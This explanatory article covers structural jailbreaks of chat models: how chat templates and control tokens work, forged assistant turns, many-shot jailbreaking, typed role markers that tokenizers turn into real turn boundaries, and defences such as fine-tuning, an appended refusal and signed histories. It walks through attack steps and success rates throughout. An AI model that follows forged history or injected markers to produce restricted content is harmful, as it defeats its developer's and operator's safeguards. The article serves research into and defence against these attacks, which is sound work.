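# Jailbreaks that forge or break the structure of a conversation

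## How a conversation becomes one sequence of tokens

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that extend a piece of text by predicting what comes next. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with fraud. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply anyway. Many jailbreaks change the wording of the request, for example by wrapping it in a story or splitting it into innocent-looking pieces. Others tamper with the format, usually hidden from users, that marks who is speaking.

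### Predicting the next token

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with its own number in a fixed vocabulary. Qwen's *Key Concepts*, which documents Alibaba's models, gives the example of "tokenization" splitting into "token" and "ization", and puts the average English token at three to four characters. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software around the model picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. This repeats until the model produces a token that signals the end or the text reaches a length limit.

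Developers first train a model in this way on a huge body of text. The result, called a base model, continues documents. If it receives a single quiz question, it may answer it, but it may just as well add a second question, because many documents contain several quiz questions in a row. To get an assistant, developers train the base model further on example conversations. This later stage, called post-training, includes the safety training that teaches the model to refuse.

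Post-training changes which continuations are likely, but chat models, like base models, still only continue a sequence of tokens. This is the central point of *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, whose software library many developers use to run open models. A conversation between two parties therefore has to become a single sequence before the model can process it.

### What the chat template adds

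A chat template is a fixed pattern for this conversion. It takes a list of messages, each with a role such as "user" or "assistant", and writes them out one after another, with markers that show where each turn starts and ends and whose turn it is. Most current templates build these markers at least partly from control tokens, which are vocabulary entries that the developer reserves for structure. Of the 151,646 entries in Qwen's vocabulary, 151,643 stand for pieces of ordinary text. The other three are control tokens that mark the end of a document, the start of a turn and the end of a turn.

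A short exchange about arithmetic shows the procedure. It comes from OpenAI's guide to harmony, the format of its open-weight gpt-oss models. (A model is open-weight when anyone can download its parameters, the "weights", and run it.)

1. A program holds a list with one message. Its role is "user" and its content is "What is 2 + 2?"
2. The template writes a control token that opens a message, then the word "user", a control token that separates this header from the content, the question itself, and a control token that closes the message.
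3. The template opens a second message, writes the word "assistant" in its header, and stops there.
4. The model continues from that point. It first writes some reasoning, under a label that keeps it apart from the answer, then the answer "2 + 2 = 4." and a control token that signals that it has finished.
5. The user asks a second question, "What about 9 / 2?" The program drops the reasoning, swaps the finishing token for the usual closing one, appends the new question as another user message, and opens another assistant message. The whole sequence, from the first token on, goes back into the model.

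The third step matters because a model that doesn't get the opening of an assistant turn may continue the user's message instead of replying to it, according to Hugging Face. The tokens are the model's only signal that its turn has come. In gpt-oss, control tokens are represented as numbers, just like text tokens. The answer "2 + 2 = 4." is 17, 659, 220, 17, 314, 220, 19, 13, and the token that opens a message is 200006.

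A compact notation for this pattern comes from Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ChatBug*. A single request is

*x* = *b* + *r*₁ + *m* + *e* + *b* + *r*₂

where + means concatenation. Here *b* is the token that begins a turn, *r*₁ the marker of the user role, *m* the message, *e* the token that ends the turn, and *r*₂ the marker of the assistant role. (For gpt-oss, *r* stands for the whole header.) With *a* for the assistant's first answer, and *m*₁ and *m*₂ for the two questions, the second request in the arithmetic example becomes

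*b* + *r*₁ + *m*₁ + *e* + *b* + *r*₂ + *a* + *e* + *b* + *r*₁ + *m*₂ + *e* + *b* + *r*₂.

The model generated *a* in response to the first request. In the second request, *a* is input like everything else, and only the marker in front of it identifies it as the model's output.

Templates differ from model to model. Hugging Face shows two chat models built on the same base model, Mistral-7B, that use quite different markers, and warns that either would perform drastically worse with the wrong ones. Google's *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting* records that Google replaced the control tokens between two generations of Gemma. Changing the template after post-training can make a model worse. In *Dialogue Injection Attack*, Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected answers to 10,000 prompts from the small model Gemma-2-2B, put the prompts and answers in the template of another model, Llama-3, and trained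 Gemma on the result. Its score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well models follow instructions, fell from 41.2 to 28.8. Companies that build on an open model therefore have good reason to keep its template, which is public.

### Where refusals are learned

Post-training binds the model's behaviour to this pattern. In its simplest form, supervised fine-tuning, the model receives example conversations and developers adjust it to make the example text more probable. The quantity they minimise is the loss, which Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer* gives as

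*L* = −Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁),

a sum over the tokens *y*ₜ of the example. A token adds a lot to the loss if the model gave it a low probability, and little if the model all but expected it.

Developers usually leave part of the sequence out of the sum, a practice known as loss masking. The user's messages stay in the input and influence the predictions that follow, but the model isn't trained to produce them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the model should learn to write the assistant's response and doesn't need to predict the user's question. Developers differ on which parts to mask. Meng and colleagues describe the typical loss as covering only the final response, while Hugging Face's training library has a setting that counts all the assistant's messages in a conversation. The developers of the Polish model Bielik masked the control tokens as well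 as the user's instructions, according to the *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025).

Refusals enter in the same way. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, describe safety training as fine-tuning on harmful queries paired with refusals. Written out with the template, each such pair raises one particular probability:

*p*(refusal | *b* + *r*₁ + *m* + *e* + *b* + *r*₂).

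The expression covers a harmful message inside an intact user turn, followed by a newly opened assistant turn. It does not cover the same message with no markers, with another model's markers, or followed by an assistant turn that already contains half a sentence of agreement. A model may well refuse in those cases too, since training is meant to generalize beyond the training set, but the loss does not enforce this. Xue and colleagues found that models learn to associate refusal with linguistic cues in the training queries, including harmless ones, which is why safety-trained models also refuse innocent requests. Their study concerns the wording of queries, so experiments would be needed to show whether template markers serve as cues in a similar way.

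Masking also means that the loss doesn't require the model to distinguish its own earlier text from text someone else put in the assistant's role. The earlier assistant turns in a training conversation come from a dataset, and the model being trained may not have written any of them.

### A model without memory

That matters more because the model keeps no record of what it has written between requests. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the interface as stateless by default, so a program has to send the full conversation with each request. It adds, "Earlier assistant messages don't have to come from Claude." Developers have legitimate uses for this, such as showing the model a few sample answers in the style they want. It also allows a forged turn, which is text presented to the model as an earlier assistant message, though the model never wrote it.

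Companies now offer to store the conversation on their own servers. OpenAI lets developers refer to a saved conversation or to a previous response, and Anthropic is testing "message threads" that expire five minutes after the last request. This saves developers from resending the transcript, but the model still processes all the earlier tokens each time, so OpenAI still bills them as input. Both companies also still let developers send a history they wrote themselves instead.

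### Who writes which part

An attacker's options depend on which parts of the sequence they can write. The table sets out four levels of access.

| Access level | Who has it | What they write | What the software adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text box | A person using a chat website or app | The message *m* of the current user turn | All markers, the system message, the earlier turns |
| Role-labelled messages | A developer calling a chat model from a program | System message, user messages, earlier assistant messages, tool results; with some models the first words of the reply | The markers around each message |
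| Raw sequence | Someone running the weights, or using an interface that completes plain text | Every token, markers included | Nothing |
| Outside content | The author of a web page that an AI agent reads | Text inside a tool result | The markers around the tool result, and all other turns |

The system message in the table contains the service operator's instructions for how the model should behave, and it usually comes at the start. An agent is a model that can call tools, such as a browser, and receives their output as part of the sequence.

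An attacker typing in the text box is meant to control only *m*. They can also type characters that look like markers, but these act as markers only if the service converts them into real control tokens. A developer who sends role-labelled messages doesn't need to forge markers to add an assistant message, because the interface accepts one directly. The interface doesn't give developers control of the markers themselves, however, so Jiang and colleagues could not test altered templates on Claude or Gemini. Developers also can't always write every part of the assistant's turn. OpenAI returns its models' reasoning in encrypted form, and Anthropic's interface rejects prefilling, in which a developer fixes the first words of the reply, for models released after the Claude 4.5 generation. None of these limits apply to someone who has the model's weights.

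Text from a web page nominally has the least authority over the model, and how little depends on the template. In OpenAI's harmony format, tool output has its own role, which ranks last when instructions conflict, after system, developer, user and assistant, in that order. Qwen's template puts tool results inside a user turn, between tags, and treats them as "special user messages", so the role marker alone does not distinguish a stranger's web page from the user's own messages.

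Security researchers more often sort attackers by what they know about the model. Meng and colleagues define a white-box attacker as one who works with the model's parameters, a gray-box attacker as one who can run the model but does no training, and a black-box attacker as one who only sends inputs and sees outputs. An attacker's category in one scheme doesn't determine their category in the other. For example, a developer with an ordinary account is a black-box attacker but can write the assistant's entire history.

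### Forging, breaking and rewording

Structural jailbreaks differ from jailbreaks that reword the request. Rewording changes *m* and leaves *b*, *r*₁, *e* and *r*₂ where the template put them, so the model receives a well-formed conversation with an unusual message in it.

Forging puts false content into the conversation and tries to keep the format valid. A developer can insert *b* + *r*₂ + *a* + *e* before the real question, where *a* is an agreeable answer that the model never gave. A user at a text box can try the same thing by typing markers into *m*. Someone who can prefill writes the start of the reply after the last *r*₂. In each case, the model receives one party's tokens under another party's marker.

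An attacker can break the structure without inventing a speaker by sending *m* with no markers or with a different model's markers. This moves the request out of the pattern in which the model learned to refuse. Jiang and colleagues call this a format mismatch, and they too separate it from jailbreaks that rewrite *m* inside an intact template. An attacker can also break the template and rewrite *m* at once.

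An operator can block some structural attacks with ordinary software, for example by rejecting any request that ends in an assistant message. Rewording can't be blocked this way, because users have to be able to write what they like in *m*.

### Counting successes

Studies of all these attacks report an attack success rate, which is the fraction of harmful test requests for which the attack worked. They define success differently, and the definition can change the rate a lot.

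The older method, which takes less compute, uses a script to compare each response with a list of refusal phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot" and records a success if none of them occurs. The other method judges whether the response is harmful, usually with a second language model. The first tends to give higher success rates, since a response can avoid every phrase on the list and still be useless to the attacker because it changes the subject, stays vague, or is nonsense. *Efficient and Stealthy Jailbreak Attacks via Adversarial Prompt Distillation* (2025) reports that one attack on GPT-4 succeeded 96.4% of the time by refusal phrases and 69.2% by judged harm. So in at least 27% of attempts, the response contained no listed refusal phrase but was not judged harmful.

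Recorded success rates may overstate how well attacks that break the template work. A model without its usual markers may ramble or continue the user's message, and a script that searches for refusal phrases will count either response as a successful jailbreak.

This ordering doesn't always hold. In one of the tests by Jiang and colleagues, Google's Gemini scored 70.2% by refusal phrases and 83.5% by judged harm. Responses that open with an apology and then answer anyway would produce such a result, as would a judge that rates harmless responses as harmful.

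Judging whether a response is harmful is also an imperfect way to measure a jailbreak's success. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) points out that a response can contain toxic language without answering the request, and that a harmful answer can use neutral language. Some newer methods therefore grade how far a response fulfils the request. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) takes one such grading scheme from the StrongREJECT benchmark. Under this scheme, a response that doesn't refuse but gets the lowest marks on both of the other ratings scores zero, the same as a refusal, whereas refusal matching would count it as a full success.

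The measured success rate also depends on the number of attempts. When an attack produced several responses to one request, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* counted the request as a success under refusal matching if any response lacked the listed phrases. An attack with ten tries has ten chances to meet that condition. Two equally strong attacks may therefore have success rates of 90% in one study and 60% in another.

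## Invented turns in the conversation history

An attacker who can send role-labelled messages can invent turns that the assistant never wrote. Some attacks invent a single turn, and others invent hundreds.

### One forged turn

Russinovich and Salem (2025) of Microsoft, in *Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think*, describe the Context Compliance Attack, a version that takes only one invented message. Suppose a bookshop tells its assistant never to give away the ending of a novel.

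1. The attacker writes a user message about a detective novel.
2. They add an assistant message that the model never wrote. It discusses the novel, says that it can also explain the ending, and asks whether the reader would like that.
3. They add a user message that accepts the offer.
4. They send all three messages in one request, and the model writes the next assistant turn. After an offer and an acceptance, the likeliest continuation is the ending.

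The model receives a well-formed conversation whose last user message is little more than a "yes". Safety training makes a refusal more likely immediately after a forbidden request, but here the topic came up earlier and was followed by an invented turn in which the assistant has already agreed.

Russinovich and Salem tested this on eighteen models and eleven topics, including drug synthesis, ransomware, a phone scam and a profane rant about inflation. Llama-3.1 (in both sizes tested) and Gemini 2.0 Flash complied on all eleven. GPT-4.5 complied on nine, and OpenAI's reasoning models o3-mini and o1 complied on eight and six. Both Llama-2 models refused everything, and Russinovich and Salem don't explain why they differed from Llama-3.1. Explicit sexual content was the hardest to elicit overall, and none of the four OpenAI models gave instructions for explosives, so a forged agreement doesn't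 overcome every refusal.

They counted a topic as a success if the model produced the restricted content in any of five trials, and they checked the outputs by hand. Under this generous rule, an attack that works one time in five would count as successful on about two topics out of three, since 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67. But most tasks succeeded on the first attempt, so the extra trials probably didn't inflate the results much.

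A bigger gap is that the paper doesn't report how the same models responded to the same requests without the forged turn. It's fairly obvious that they would refuse to write ransomware, but they might well write a rant about inflation or describe a fist fight for anyone who asks. Compliance on those topics is weak evidence that the attack works unless the model normally refuses them. Russinovich and Salem also noticed that a model that had complied once seemed more willing to reveal related details, but they give no figures for this. Others can run the missing comparisons, because the attack is now part of PyRIT, Microsoft's toolkit for testing AI systems.

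### Do models trust their own past messages?

*Trojan Horse Prompting* (Duan and Qian, 2025) puts more of the attack into the forged turn. That turn contains the harmful instructions, and the user's last message only tells the model to go ahead. The attack targeted a version of Gemini 2.0 that generates images, so the forged turn could also include a picture the model had supposedly already produced.

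They hypothesise that the attack works because developers train models at length to refuse harmful requests from users, but don't train them to question messages marked as the assistant's. The assistant messages in the training data are examples of good behaviour, so the model learns to treat any message marked this way as safe.

The paper contains very little evidence for this. Duan and Qian claim in the abstract that their attack has a significantly higher success rate than existing attacks, and they promise ablations, which test a method by removing one ingredient at a time. However, their results consist of a few sample images, with no success rates, and the "Discussion and Conclusion" section contains only the words "Work in progress". They base their argument about training on a general account of how companies train chat models, and did not examine the training data of Gemini or any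 other model.

Part of the argument is still plausible, because the usual loss masking doesn't train a model to check who wrote its earlier turns. But the claim that models never learn to question those turns goes much further. Training conversations in which the assistant misbehaves and then recovers would teach a model to question them, and outsiders can't see how many of these conversations a company uses. Llama-2's refusals are also hard to reconcile with the idea that models accept whatever appears in their past turns.

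A proper test would place the same text under the assistant's marker and under the user's, and compare the results. Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) come close in *When AI Meets the Web*, a study of chatbots on public websites. Their attacks are prompt injections, which get a model to override the instructions of whoever runs the application, whereas a jailbreak gets past the limits set by the model's own developer. They gave eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google the role of a sales agent for water bottles, and tried to make each one reveal its system message, write Python code, or post an attacker's link to a company-wide channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service. They put the adversarial instructions either in a forged assistant message or in the user's message.

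The table gives the average number of successes in ten runs. The "hardened" system message told the model to stick to its role, and the strictest one also prohibited coding.

| Attacker's goal | System message | Forged assistant message | User message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal the system message | Basic | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| | Hardened | 3.8 | 0 |
| | Hardened, no coding | 4.2 | 0.1 |
| Write code | Basic | 5.9 | 1.0 |
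| | Hardened | 3.8 | 0 |
| | Hardened, no coding | 1.5 | 0 |
| Misuse the Slack tool | Basic | 4.8 | 3.7 |
| | Hardened | 6.7 | 3.8 |
| | Hardened, no coding | 7.1 | 3.7 |

The forged assistant message did better in every row, often by a wide margin, though the user message sometimes worked better on individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash revealed the basic system message in nine runs out of ten when the instructions came from the user, and in one when they came from a forged assistant turn.

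These results support the idea that text gains influence from the assistant's marker, but the two versions of the attack differed in layout as well as role. The forged version spread the attack over two messages, while the user version put the instructions and the question in one. The experiment shows that a forged assistant turn can override an operator's instructions more easily than a user message can. It doesn't show the same for refusals of harmful requests, because the task was to write a short Python program, which models aren't safety-trained to refuse.

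### Many forged turns

An attacker can also invent dozens or hundreds of exchanges, a technique called many-shot jailbreaking. In each exchange, a user asks for something forbidden and the assistant provides it. The attacker's real request comes last. In the bookshop example, the attacker would write a long series of questions about different novels, with invented replies in which the assistant gives away each ending, and then ask about the novel they care about.

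*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) found that five invented exchanges had no effect on Claude 2.0, while 256 worked consistently. The tasks ranged from insulting the user to giving violent or deceitful answers. The method also worked on several other models, although Llama 2 70B's 4,096-token limit restricted the number of exchanges.

Their explanation is in-context learning, a model's ability to learn a task from examples in its input, with no change to its parameters. If the input lists English words with their French translations and ends with another English word, the model will supply the French. Developers routinely rely on this ability. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking*, a summary of the research for a wider audience, describes the attack as a special case of in-context learning. The examples show the assistant answering forbidden questions, and the model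 continues the pattern.

The forged turn in the Context Compliance Attack commits the assistant to one particular answer, whereas the earlier exchanges in many-shot jailbreaking can be about entirely different requests. An attacker can write all of these exchanges as a transcript inside a single user message, without real markers, so the attack is available to someone with only a text box.

### The power law

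Anil and colleagues measured the attack by the probability that the model assigns to a given harmful answer. Such probabilities are often tiny, so it is easier to work with the negative log-likelihood, NLL = −log *p*. It is large when the answer is very improbable and approaches zero as the answer becomes certain. As the number of examples *n* grows, the NLL falls along a power law, which in its simplest form is

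NLL(*n*) = *C* · *n*^(−*α*).

Here *C* is the NLL with one example, and *α* determines how fast it falls. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log NLL(*n*) = log *C* − *α* log *n*,

so the measurements lie on a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Its intercept is log *C* and its slope is −*α*.

Some invented numbers show what this means for an attacker. Let *C* = 20 and *α* = 0.5, so that NLL(*n*) = 20/√*n*.

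| Forged exchanges | NLL | Probability of the harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | about 1 in 500 million |
| 4 | 10 | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 16 | 5 | about 1 in 150 |
| 64 | 2.5 | about 1 in 12 |
| 256 | 1.25 | about 1 in 3.5 |

Each fourfold increase in the number of examples halves the NLL. This decline is smooth, but someone who saw only the model's responses would notice almost no change up to 16 examples and then a sudden collapse. This matches the pattern with Claude 2.0, where five examples did nothing and 256 worked. The last column also underestimates the danger, because it covers one exact answer, and a harmful request usually has many harmful answers.

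Safety training that lowers *α* can lengthen the attack far more than training that raises *C*. Suppose additional training doubles *C* to 40 and leaves *α* alone. The attacker then reaches an NLL of 1.25 at *n* = (40/1.25)² = 1,024, four times as many examples as before. If the training instead halves *α* to 0.25 and leaves *C* at 20, the attacker needs (20/1.25)⁴ = 65,536 examples. A model with a bigger context window has room for the longer attack that a higher *C* requires, but a lower *α* can make the attack impractical.

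Anil and colleagues found that fine-tuning only raised the intercept. Rylan Schaeffer, a co-author, writes on his website that it "merely increased the necessary number of shots", a shot being one example. Modifying the prompt worked better, in one case reducing the attack's effectiveness from 61% to 2%. The same power law describes how models learn harmless tasks, such as answering trivia questions, from examples. A defence that suppressed in-context learning would therefore damage an ability that developers want to keep.

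### Training a model to break the pattern

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) obtained a more encouraging result in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, on about 4,000 examples. Some were many-shot attacks that ended with the assistant refusing, or answering politely where the earlier turns had been insulting. Half of these attacks used the model's real role markers for the forged turns, and the other half used improvised markers inside a user message. The remaining examples were ordinary conversations and number sequences to continue, included so that the model would keep its normal manner and its ability to learn from examples.

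In the attack examples, they computed the loss only on the final, well-behaved response. This trained the model to refuse after a long run of compliant turns marked as its own, which is the kind of training Duan and Qian suppose is missing.

The test covered three sets of harmful questions and one set of prompts meant to elicit insults. Only the first set of questions and the insult prompts came from sources also used for the training data. The table gives the share of 100 responses that Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated inappropriate. Each request followed 48 forged exchanges, except in the third set of questions, where each followed 28.

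| Test set | Original model, real markers | Original model, improvised markers | Fine-tuned model, real markers | Fine-tuned model, improvised markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, set 1 | 44% | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| Harmful questions, set 2 | 29% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Harmful questions, set 3 | 21% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Insults | 96% | 73% | 0% | 1% |

The columns for improvised markers represent a service that removes real markers from what users type, so that attackers have to make up their own. For the original model, removing the real markers was enough to nearly eliminate the harmful answers but not the insults. The result is also relevant to the question of trust in past turns, because the same kind of example had much more effect under the real assistant marker than under an imitation. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that part of the difference arose because the model was weak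 and may not have recognised the imitations as a dialogue. A more capable model might recognise and follow them.

Fine-tuning worked in both conditions and also flattened the slope of the power law, in some cases to zero. Ackerman and Panickssery think that Anil and colleagues did not flatten the slope because their training data lacked examples with improvised markers. This is a guess, because the two studies also used different models and data. Some slope remained on the first set of questions, where Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that jailbreaks would reappear at around 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. That is about four times the 8,192 tokens they give as the model's context length.

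Fine-tuning had modest side effects. The fine-tuned model refused fewer innocent requests than the original, and its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation over two turns, fell from 7.85 to 7.73, well within the margin of error. When two AI judges compared replies in long harmless conversations, they preferred the original model's about 52–59% of the time and the fine-tuned model's about 18–23%. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute this to a change in style, with fewer lists and less explanation, and expect that a larger and more varied set of ordinary conversations would fix it.

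They also tried a variant that computed the loss on some of the forged turns as well, to help the model tell real turns from forged ones. This flattened the slope remarkably well, but it also trained the model to predict bad behaviour, so they dropped it as too dangerous.

### Adding one refusal at the end

Fine-tuning requires access to the model's weights. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose SafeEnd, a defence that changes only the input. The service appends to every prompt a fixed example of the assistant refusing a harmful request.

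The idea came from measurements inside two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. As a model processes text, it represents each token as a list of numbers called activations. Chen and colleagues used collections of harmful and harmless prompts to find the directions in which these numbers vary most, and these directions largely separated the two kinds of prompt. They then placed the same harmful request after different numbers of forged exchanges. With one exchange, the activations at the end of the request lay among those of the harmful prompts. They moved steadily towards those of the harmless prompts with 2, 4 and 8 exchanges, and lay among them with 16.

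To explain this drift, Chen and colleagues treat in-context learning as a temporary form of fine-tuning. If *Z* stands for the activations of the request, *θ* for the model's parameters, *L*ᵢ for the loss on the *i*-th forged exchange and *η* for the size of a training step, then *N* exchanges shift the activations by approximately

Δ*Z* ≈ −(*η*/*N*) Σ ∇*Z* · ∇*L*ᵢ.

The formula gives the shift that a small training step on the same harmful exchanges would produce. Chen and colleagues describe this as a proof, but the measured drift is better evidence than the theory. The derivation assumes that the context acts like a training step and then works out what that step would do. The formula also averages over the examples, so it doesn't explain why 16 examples move the activations further than 2, unless the step size grows with *N*.

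Whatever the mechanism, the defence did well in their tests, which used 32 forged exchanges and requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful test requests. An attack counted as successful if LlamaGuard-3, a model that Meta trained to classify harmful text, judged the response harmful.

| Model | No defence | With the added refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5% | 3.5% |
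| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 4.2% |

Two existing methods that retrain the model left the attack's success rate on Llama at 25% and 28%. With the added refusal, the rate never rose above 4.2%, even as the attack grew to 256 forged exchanges. The undefended rate for Qwen at 32 exchanges is 39.5% in the main results but 22.0% in the experiment on longer attacks.

The defense added about 0.05 seconds per request in a test with 64 forged exchanges. Llama's average score over seven tests of general ability fell from 33.9 to 33.6. Llama's rate of unnecessary refusals hardly changed, but Qwen's doubled from 1.6% to 3.2% on one of the two tests that measured it.

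The position of the example mattered a lot. At the start of the context it reduced Llama's 63.5% only to 58.0%, and in the middle to 42.5%. This fits the simple explanation that the model gives a lot of weight to the most recent example. It fits the proposed mechanism less well, because these models process text from left to right. An example placed after the request can't change the activations of the request itself, only what the model computes from there on.

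All the attacks in the study are older than the defence. An attacker who knows about the added refusal could try to counter it, for instance by forging exchanges in which the assistant refuses one question and then answers the next. Until someone tests this, the low success rates apply only to attackers who don't know about the defence. The defence also doesn't work against someone who runs the weights on their own computer, because they can leave the added refusal out.

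### Keeping the history or signing it

A service can also prevent forged turns from reaching the model. Russinovich and Salem suggest storing the conversation on the server and accepting only the new user message from the client (the user's program or browser). They warn that storing every user's chats could be expensive. Their other suggestion is to leave the history with the client but sign it, so that the server can detect changes.

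A simple signing scheme uses a secret key *k* that only the server has. With each reply, the server sends a short tag *t* = *F*(*k*, *h*), computed from the key and the full history *h*. The client returns both *h* and *t* with the next request. The server computes the tag again and rejects the request if the two don't match. Changing a single character of an assistant turn changes the tag, and an attacker can't work out the new one without *k*. The tag has to cover the whole history, including the order of the turns, because otherwise an attacker could build a misleading conversation out of genuine turns.

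*Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom, 2026) illustrates why the secret key is essential. The researchers stored a plain digest of the history, a fingerprint that anyone can compute from the text. They then altered past turns to insert false statements and compared digests before each model call. The check caught all 126 altered histories on each of two models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, and raised no false alarms in 600 unaltered sessions. But it caught none of 20 attacks in which the attacker also replaced the stored digest with one that matched the altered text. It also caught none of 20 attacks that put the false statement in the current message and left the history unchanged.

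That last result shows a limit of all such schemes. A many-shot attack written as a transcript inside one user message passes the check because the user really sent that message. An attack that persuades the model to agree to something over several genuine turns also passes. Giovanny and colleagues stress that a valid history shows only what the system stored, and that the stored text can still be false.

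Their study also suggests that not every altered history is dangerous. Without a defence, the models they tested adopted the planted falsehoods in only 0.1% to 5.6% of responses, depending on the model and the type of alteration. These falsehoods were factual errors, such as a wrong premise attributed to the model's earlier answer, so the rates don't directly measure how models respond to harmful requests. For one model and type of alteration, the defence didn't reduce the rate, because the user's next question repeated the false premise anyway.

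Median response times were 12–14% longer with the check, above the 5% limit that Giovanny and colleagues had set. The difference was about half a second on one model and over three seconds on the other. Computing a digest takes only microseconds, so most of the difference probably reflects variation in the hosted services that ran the models.

### Why developers want to edit the history

Signing takes few resources, but requiring it for every conversation would restrict what developers can do. They may write sample answers, shorten old turns to save tokens, let users edit earlier messages, or continue a conversation that began with another company's model. Each of these changes would invalidate the signature. Researchers who test models for safety also need to be able to give them invented histories.

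One option is for the provider to sign only the parts of the conversation that developers have no reason to write. OpenAI's encrypted reasoning works somewhat like this, since a program can pass it back to the model but can't write it. A more general solution is to let developers edit the history and prevent their customers from doing so. The developer's own software has to enforce this, because the provider receives one list of messages and can't tell who wrote which.

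Kaya and colleagues studied 17 plugins that let website owners add a chatbot with little programming, and found them on 10,417 sites in a web archive from August 2024. Some plugins keep the conversation on a server, some use a storage feature of the model's provider, and three rely on a continuous connection that preserves it. Eight plugins, found on about 8,000 of the sites, leave the history in the visitor's browser, which sends it back with each new message. None of these eight checked whether the visitor had changed the history.

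A visitor to one of these sites could therefore write assistant messages, as a developer can. Seven of the eight plugins also accepted forged system messages, which the model treats as instructions from the operator. Website owners would have had trouble noticing, because the plugins' logs did not show the forged messages. The number of sites somewhat overstates the exposure, since only 125 of 200 sites checked manually from the full list had a working chatbot.

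Kaya and colleagues also tested 300 live sites that used the most popular plugin, trying to get each chatbot to reveal its system message. A plain request from the user worked on 1% of them, a forged assistant message on 55%, and a forged system message on 56%. Here too the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of forgery, because only the forged messages contained explicit instructions to reveal the text. Even so, the live tests show that forged turns work outside the laboratory, against chatbots whose operators had mostly told them to stay on topic.

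After Kaya and colleagues reported the problem, the developer of the most popular plugin fixed it. That plugin accounted for about half of the affected sites. The developer of the second most popular plugin added a warning to the logs, but the plugin still accepted forged histories.

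## Role markers typed into messages and tool outputs

An attacker who can't add messages to the history can still type the characters of a role marker into a chat window or a web page. The tokenizer, the software that converts text into token numbers, determines whether the model receives them as a real boundary between turns.

### One string, two encodings

Microsoft's small model Phi-3-mini marks the start of an assistant turn with the word "assistant" between two vertical bars, inside angle brackets. *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens* (Willison, 2024) shows two ways to encode those 13 characters if, for example, a programmer pastes them into a message and asks what they mean.

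| Encoding | Token numbers |
|---|---|
| One control token | 32001 |
| Ordinary text | 529, 29989, 465, 22137, 29989, 29958 |

The template uses token 32001 to open the assistant's turn. The six other numbers stand for pieces of a string that only looks like that token (29989 occurs twice because the string has two vertical bars). Both encodings convert back to the same characters, so a reader can't tell from a text-only log which one the model received.

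In Hugging Face's software, the `split_special_tokens` setting determines whether a typed role marker becomes a control token or ordinary text. The *Transformers documentation* gives the default as `False`, which produces the control token. Developers who want ordinary text have to set it to `True`.

The default is convenient because the same tokenizer usually handles the template and the messages. The template has to produce control tokens, and the simplest way is to write them as text for the tokenizer to convert. But once the software joins the template and the messages into one string, the tokenizer can't distinguish the user's characters from the template's.

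In *Nameless Tokenization*, Yang, Jang and Lim (2026) examined 256 tokenizers of widely downloaded chat models. Under default settings, all of them converted some typed marker into a real control token, and 99.6% also did so through Hugging Face's standard function for applying a template. Willison had expected that function to handle typed markers correctly, though he wanted confirmation.

56.6% of the tokenizers still converted at least one marker with `split_special_tokens` switched on. The setting affects only tokens that developers have registered as "special", and many don't register the markers for tool calls, tool results and reasoning. The gap affected 84.7% of the Qwen tokenizers but none of those from Meta, Google or OpenAI.

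### The comparison with SQL injection

Willison's post includes a warning from Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who compared this default to SQL injection. A careless bookshop website might look up a novel by inserting whatever the visitor types between two quotation marks in a command written in SQL, a database language. A visitor who types a quotation mark ends the title early, and the database runs the rest of their text as part of the command. In a chat, the control token that ends a turn works like that quotation mark.

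The comparison also suggests a repair. Programmers prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the text as a command. A chat service can likewise encode messages separately from the template. If *C* is the set of control tokens that the template uses, and *E*(*t*) the set of tokens that the encoder produces from a text *t*, the service needs

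*E*(*t*) ∩ *C* = ∅ for every *t*.

Yang and colleagues meet this condition by encoding messages with a second copy of the tokenizer, from which they delete the table that links markers to control tokens. The software inserts the control tokens' numbers directly where the template places them. On prompts without an attack, the resulting token sequence was identical to the normal one.

The comparison with SQL injection fails at the next step, because a language model receives the message and the template as one sequence and may follow an instruction anywhere in it, with or without a forged boundary. A database that receives text separately treats it as data, whatever it contains. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that current models "simply do not enforce a security boundary" between instructions and data.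 TechRadar's *Prompt injection attacks might 'never be properly mitigated' UK NCSC warns* summarises his advice to treat models as "confusable deputies" and limit the damage that a compromised output can do.

### Closing the user's turn from inside the message

The Dialogue Injection Attack, which Meng and colleagues published in March 2025, uses typed markers to put forged turns inside a single message. Suppose a customer wants a bookshop's assistant to reveal the ending of a novel. In the notation for templates, they type

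*m* = *m*₁ + *e* + *b* + *r*₂ + *a* + *e* + *b* + *r*₁ + *m*₂,

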